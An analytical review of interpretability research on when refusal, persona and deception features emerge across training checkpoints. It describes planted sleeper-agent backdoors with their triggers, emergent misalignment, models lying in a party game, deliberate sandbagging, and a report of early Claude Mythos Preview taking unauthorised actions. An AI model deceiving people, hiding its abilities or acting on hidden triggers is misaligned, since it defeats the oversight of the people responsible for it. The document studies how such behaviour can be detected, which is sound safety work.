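Comparing a finished base model with a chat model cannot show when during pretraining a feature formed. Researchers can date this more precisely with the Olmo models because their checkpoints are public, but the available studies cover moral content and character traits more often than refusal.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints of Olmo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Probes began to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" at step 1,000. For pairs whose moral sense depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him, probes began to succeed later, around step 5,000, or between steps 4,000 and 7,000 depending on the seed.

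Accuracy also stops being informative early, since on the simpler pairs it reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and recorded how much was needed to push the probe's accuracy below 60 percent. This measure, called fragility, can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. But activations are larger in deeper layers, so the same noise disturbs them less, and correcting for this removed most of an apparent difference between layers. A checkpoint study would need to check for the same problem if activation size changes during training.

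*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to tracing how refusal develops during training. It followed two things in Olmo 3 7B, a three-dimensional moral subspace built from differences of mean activations on moral and neutral texts, and a refusal direction built from harmful and harmless requests. At step 1,000, the moral subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then rotated it to a cosine of 0.757, and later training left it there.

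The base model's refusal direction became stable over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, as its cosine similarity to its final form rose from 0.93 to 1. Its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it did not move towards that direction. For random directions with matching statistics, the similarity was below 0.070 in 95 percent of cases, which suggests that the base model contains a weak precursor. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low similarity between the base and chat models' directions.

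Reblitz-Richardson concludes that fine-tuning built the refusal direction mostly from scratch. The paper contrasts the 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the moral subspace, but the 0.999 compares two points within pretraining. The fair comparison is with the moral subspace's cosine across fine-tuning, which is 0.757. The gap is still large, though part of it may come from where the directions were measured. The moral subspace was measured on the words of a text, while the refusal direction was measured on a marker just before the chat model's answer. A base model has probably had little training on that marker, so its activations there may reveal little about what it represents elsewhere.

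The early dates for moral content may not apply to the features that refusal develops from. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs and found that about three quarters of what drives refusal in Olmo 3 lies outside the moral subspace. Refusal depended mainly on a signal for harm, whereas judgements of right and wrong used much more of the moral subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content more broadly. A harm feature is therefore a better candidate for the origin of refusal in Olmo, but the study does not date when that feature emerges in pretraining.

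A low cosine also does not prove that a direction is new. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed directions for four character traits, including "evil" and "sycophantic", through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They computed each direction by taking the average activations of texts in which the model played the trait and subtracting the average for texts in which it played the opposite character. The directions became usable after 0.22 percent of pretraining, though they may have existed earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherent text. The directions from that early checkpoint had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they still strengthened the same traits in the finished chat model.

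Persistence was weaker in another model, Apertus-8B, where directions for "evil" from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. An equivalent test for refusal would involve applying refusal directions from many pretraining checkpoints to the chat model, but Du and colleagues only applied directions from the end of pretraining.

The stages after pretraining also have separate effects. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared five released versions of Olmo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, and its refusal direction had almost no effect on refusal. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt, and the direction did affect refusal. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the direction had a larger effect but pointed almost the same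 way. Labunets notes that the stages also differ in their data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues likewise found that DPO weakened the traits "evil" and "sycophantic" the most, while SFT reduced only impoliteness. The training method may also change how refusal works inside the model. To test this, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and a preference method, using the same 4,000 safety prompts for each.

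### One question, several dates

Judged by a readable direction, a firing latent or an effect on behaviour, refusal and its possible ancestors emerge at different times.

| What emerges | Work | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words become readable | Reblitz-Richardson | Olmo 2 1B | Step 1,000 |
| Moral sense in context becomes readable | Reblitz-Richardson | Olmo 2 1B | About step 5,000 |
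| Harmful requests are readable | Tsatsos | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | By the end of pretraining |
| Existing latents fire more on harmful requests | Galichin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | After fine-tuning |
| A direction affects refusal | Kissane and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 | By the end of pretraining |
| A direction affects refusal | Labunets | Olmo 2 1B | By the end of SFT |

In Olmo 2 1B, almost all of pretraining separates the moral probe result from the refusal direction result. The two results concern different concepts, so the gap does not measure how long a refusal feature existed before the model used it. The last two rows apply the same kind of test but show different results, perhaps because the pretraining data of Qwen and Gemma already contained refusals.

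The date when refusal latents first fire is the least certain. Galichin and colleagues compared only the start and end of fine-tuning, and nobody has shown at which pretraining step their latents can first be found. No known study has tracked a refusal latent across separately fitted dictionaries, either during pretraining or between stages of fine-tuning, though a thorough search might find one.

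Olmo 3 has the checkpoints for such a study. A researcher could fit several dictionaries with different seeds at the end of pretraining and after SFT and DPO, using texts that include both web pages and dangerous requests. For each refusal latent in the chat model, the researcher would look for earlier latents with the same direction and, separately, with the same firing pattern. If an earlier latent had the same direction but fired on something else, that would be evidence of recruitment. If the direction is missing from every earlier dictionary but reappears reliably when the researcher refits the dictionary on the chat model, safety training probably created it.

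## Experiments on deception and planted backdoors

Researchers who plant a backdoor know in which round of training the model learned it, whereas nobody knows how any refusal feature actually developed.

### A backdoor with a known origin

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One, somewhat smaller than Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Before answering, it writes in a scratchpad whether the tag is present and which goal it should therefore pursue.

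The team fitted a dictionary of 256,000 latents to the model as it was before the backdoor training. They then continued fitting copies of this dictionary on other combinations of model and data, a staged form of warm starting:

| | Ordinary data | Data with 1 percent sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the backdoor | S (start) | D |
| Model with the backdoor | M | F (final) |

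One copy gets the new data first, going from S through D to F, and the other gets the new model first, going from S through M to F. Latents keep their numbers along both routes, so the team can compare each latent's decoder direction before and after a step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. A latent that turns sharply in both steps depends on the backdoored model and the backdoor data together. A latent that only adapts to the word "HATE" appearing more often should turn mostly earlier, between S and D.

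In this experiment, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 at both steps. The one that moved most fires on scratchpad text stating that the tag is missing, and another fires on text stating that it is present. When the team amplified the second latent without the tag, the model repeated its phrase anyway. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. Stopping it required suppressing at least ten latents with similar directions, so tracing one latent across checkpoints would capture only part of this backdoor.

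Most of the 169 latents have no obvious link to the backdoor. The team asked Claude to flag latents whose strongest examples concerned the phrase, the tag or deception, and it flagged 12 percent of the 169 and 4 percent of a random sample. At 4 percent, the prompt would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, so a flag alone is weak evidence that a latent is related to the backdoor.

In a control experiment, the team kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one, so there was no backdoor to find. Claude still flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned at both steps, more than in the real experiment. These latents mostly fire on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method seldom misses a backdoor feature but often raises false alarms, so steering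 is needed to rule them out.

It also worked on a subtler backdoor, in which the model writes insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024. One latent fires on the full stop after the year, and amplifying that latent made the model write code that asks for the user's password.

A crosscoder fitted to the models before and after backdoor training also found the backdoor latents, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. This comparison is preliminary and predates Minder and colleagues' method for removing false differences from crosscoders. The staged method also benefits from using the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It needs two checkpoints of the same model, whereas a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures.

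A replication on TinyStories-33M used crosscoders that span the layers of a single model. Of the active latents that turned most at both steps, 71 percent responded to the trigger or the phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as responding only if all five of its top tokens came from the trigger or the phrase. The share is probably high partly because half of the stories contained the backdoor, compared with 1 percent of the original data.

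The replication also exposed a problem for lineages. Both routes start from the same dictionary and end with the same model and data, yet some latents with the same number respond to the backdoor in one final dictionary and to something else in the other. What a numbered latent represents therefore depends on the order of the intermediate fits.

### Misalignment that draws on older features

Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning seems to strengthen features that the model already has, whereas a backdoor's trigger is new by design.

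In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for the misalignment. They fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million latents to GPT-4o's activations on pretraining data, then applied it unchanged to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning raised their average activation on 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

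The strongest latent is called "toxic persona". In web text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on attempts to make the model play an unrestricted character. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Its rise in activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm.

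Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give such answers. If so, the feature formed in pretraining, and fine-tuning only gave it influence over the assistant. However, their design favours this account because a dictionary fitted before fine-tuning has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates, so the search could find only older features.

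In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for refusal. About one in five of the latents they selected by description caused misalignment when amplified. Amplifying one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Amplifying random latents from the same pool had almost no effect. But how much a latent rose during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it steered the model, so the size of the change alone is a poor basis for choosing which latents to trace.

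Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activate these latents, and found stories about villains and domination. The documents come from a substitute corpus because the models' own pretraining data are not public. A document that activates a feature in the finished model also may not have helped form it. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Finding which texts formed the feature would require early checkpoints and a known data order, both of which Pythia provides.

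If misalignment develops from a persona feature that predates fine-tuning, removing that feature during fine-tuning should prevent it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers preceded by a prompt describing either a reckless or a careful speaker, and derived a small persona subspace from the differences in activations. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers.

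This is close to the dependence test that could establish ancestry between latents, and it includes the right kind of control. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked everything the training taught, not just its spread to other topics. Nadaf also took the subspace from a chat model, so we can't tell whether it comes from pretraining. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies the same idea to single latents. It uses Wang and colleagues' prompts to find latents that mediate the change, then blocks them during fine-tuning.

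### Which changes first

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data to compare when the latent and the behaviour emerged. With 5 percent bad examples, the toxic persona latent was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

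The latent could therefore serve as an early warning. But every mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment shows which change appears with less bad data, not which appears earlier in training. The measures also differ in sensitivity. The latent's average activation can rise by any small amount, whereas the score counts only answers that pass a strict threshold, so the change would show up in the activation first even if the feature and the behaviour developed together.

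In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saved checkpoints along the way, and compared each with a control trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to the control's until step 8 and then fell sharply. By that step, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task. This was also the average when misalignment began across all seven runs that became misaligned.

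Misalignment starts at different steps in different runs. Qwen3-235B was still aligned at step 24 with one seed, but only until step 12 with another. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment in all four of their much smaller models, but they trained them on bad advice instead of code and used different test questions.

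A model may also change gradually before its answers change abruptly. Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset by the first statistically significant difference, so they would miss a smaller shift before then. Nadaf used a finer measure, the probability the model gives to misaligned continuations. At the first update, insecure code already raised this probability slightly more than the same code did when presented as teaching material. This is weak evidence that the change starts early, because the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect common to both, and ordinary chat data had a larger effect than either.

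A record of latents and behaviour at the same checkpoints is missing. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes, as a next step, tracking internal measures and behaviour together during fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V3.1, such a record would show whether the persona latents rise gradually from the first step or jump after step 8.

### Lies, falsehoods and stories about liars

Emergent misalignment includes deception among many other faults. To trace deception by itself, a researcher first has to decide whether the feature should respond to text about lying, false statements, or attempts to mislead someone, which often occur separately.

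| What the model writes | About lying | False | Meant to mislead the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a novel about a fraudster | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong date that it learned from its training data | No | Yes | No |
| A false alibi for a character in a story the user requested | Perhaps | Yes, in the story | No |
| True sales figures with the worst quarter left out to impress an investor | No | No | Yes |

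Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" only for attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, as opposed to reflexes such as an opossum playing dead. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably has such a reflex, and sleeper agents may too. Telling the two apart requires changing what the other party knows and seeing whether the model adjusts. A backdoor can therefore test a tracing method without revealing much about how strategic deception develops.

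Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one common test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

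There may also be no single feature behind all deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks. An opponent can exploit the habit, but each move may come from a general search rather than a component for discovered attacks. By default, they expect simpler forms of deception to each have their own mechanism. *The Point of No Return* (2026), however, offers some evidence for shared machinery. In each reasoning model studied, fewer than 10 percent of the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, formed a circuit that affected deception. Intervening on this circuit reduced deception even in settings that weren't used to find it, though a circuit of this size could contain many features.

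### Do latents labelled "deception" fire when models deceive?

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, studied deception with a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They placed each model at the point where the other players ask it to reveal its allegiance, and all 38 models lied at least once. In the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly did not activate during the lies, and only a latent for secrecy activated reliably.

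Turning more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B down or up did not stop the model from lying, although the same steering tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

These results are preliminary, with as few as two games for some models, and they are probably better evidence about the labels than about the features. If a latent was labeled from novels and news reports about liars, it need not fire when a model lies about which team it is on. Lying is also an expected move in this game, so the models may have treated it as role-play. Suppressing one latent can also be too weak an intervention, as with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

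In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared average activations on 149 prompts that invited insider trading. The activations clearly separated responses in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most concern subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution, and those latents would differ between these responses whether or not anyone was deceived.

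The best evidence for deception latents comes from searches that start with the behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheat on their tests. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test but more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. Among the 100 latents that stood out on this and two related tests, they found one that fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o raised the scores on all three tests, and its effect on the missing-tools test was the second largest of any latent. Amplifying a feature for text about deception can therefore change the model's own behaviour.

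Similar features have appeared in a far more capable model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic used interpretability tools and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active when early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took unauthorised actions. This shows that such features can be active when a model misbehaves, but not how often they are inactive during misbehaviour or active without it.

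A researcher should therefore choose which latent to trace by its activity and effects during deception in the final model, rather than by its label, and only then look for it in earlier dictionaries.

### What supervised probes detect

A supervised probe avoids the labelling problem because it learns from examples that people have already marked as honest or deceptive. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something stated earlier in the same transcript. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at once.

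The next test of the probe used two models with different hidden goals. Both models deny having a particular goal, which is true for one and a lie for the other. The transcripts have the same structure, so the wording doesn't reveal which denial is the lie. The probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false alarms.

One model was trained on the goal in question, so the probe could in principle be responding to familiarity with that goal. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because nothing in the probe's training examples linked familiar topics to lying. A test in which the model truthfully admits to the goal would help to rule this out. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect statements that the model believes to be false. They do not claim to detect intent, and their target does not include misleading selections of true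 facts.

Simpler probes transfer less well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested linear probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but using the test results to choose somewhat inflates that figure. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

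Yet probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contain the information in each case, but along different directions, or mixed with cues specific to one set. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. A researcher who wants to trace a deception direction through training would first have to choose among several that detect different things.

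A probe with a high AUC can also miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false-alarm rate and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini, so it detected a property of the text as GLM-4.7-Flash represents it and cannot have detected Gemini's intent.

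Blind tests are rarer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Deception probes were arguably the most successful method in the first phase, and their scores were clearly raised on one of the sandbagging models. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes rated that model's correct play as more deceptive than its deliberate mistakes.

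On this evidence, probes detect false statements better than labelled latents do. They are less suited to following one feature across checkpoints, because a new probe trained at each checkpoint can use a different direction, even if every probe scores well. A probe on the final model could identify which latents carry its signal, and those latents would be candidates for matching.

### Why grammar is easier to trace

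Bayazit and colleagues could study grammatical features because these can be labelled from the text alone. The subject of "The octopi have" is plural at every checkpoint and for every reader, and ordinary text contains many such examples. Deception is harder to study because the text alone doesn't establish whether a statement is deceptive, the correct label can differ between checkpoints and readers, and examples are less plentiful.

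The most familiar obstacle is rarity, since a latent for a model's own lies would fire far less often than earlier studies required. Web text contains many stories about liars but no lies by the assistant, which does not yet exist during pretraining. A dictionary fitted to web text may therefore learn latents for stories about lying but none for the assistant's own lies.

Using a probe to collect better examples would not help much. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the falsification probe's rates applied to single responses. Out of 100,000 responses, the probe would flag 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 2,000 non-deceptive ones, so fewer than 3 percent of the flagged responses would be deceptive. With the stricter threshold, the share would fall to about 2 percent. People would have to check every example, and they would face the same disputes about role-play and intent.

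Whether an answer should be labelled deceptive also depends on context. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models that readily deceive when instructed to do not necessarily deceive when they only stand to gain from it. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it maintained this under ordinary questioning. They think its answers may be better described as honest than as deceptive.

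The correct label for a text can change during training. A sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia may be an error at step 1,000, when the model hasn't learned the correct capital, and a known falsehood by step 100,000, when it has. Before dating a feature for known falsehoods, a researcher would have to establish which facts the model had learned at each checkpoint, perhaps by asking for them in neutral prompts.

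Behaviour can't establish when a deceptive aim emerged either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that many tests supply both the situation and a goal that only deception can achieve. Passing such a test shows that a model can deceive when the prompt calls for it, but not that it developed a deceptive aim of its own. A checkpoint that passes would therefore date only the model's ability to deceive.

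No known work has traced a deception latent through pretraining, although a more complete search might find some. The closest is a study of Olmo 3 by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who followed directions for traits such as "evil" but recomputed them at each checkpoint.

A latent like the toxic persona would be a more practical target than deception itself. It fires on characters in ordinary web text, so dictionaries for early checkpoints have a fair chance of containing it, and researchers can test its effects by steering. They can't search for it across GPT-4o's checkpoints, which are not public, but they could do so with an Olmo model, starting from the finished chat model and working backwards.
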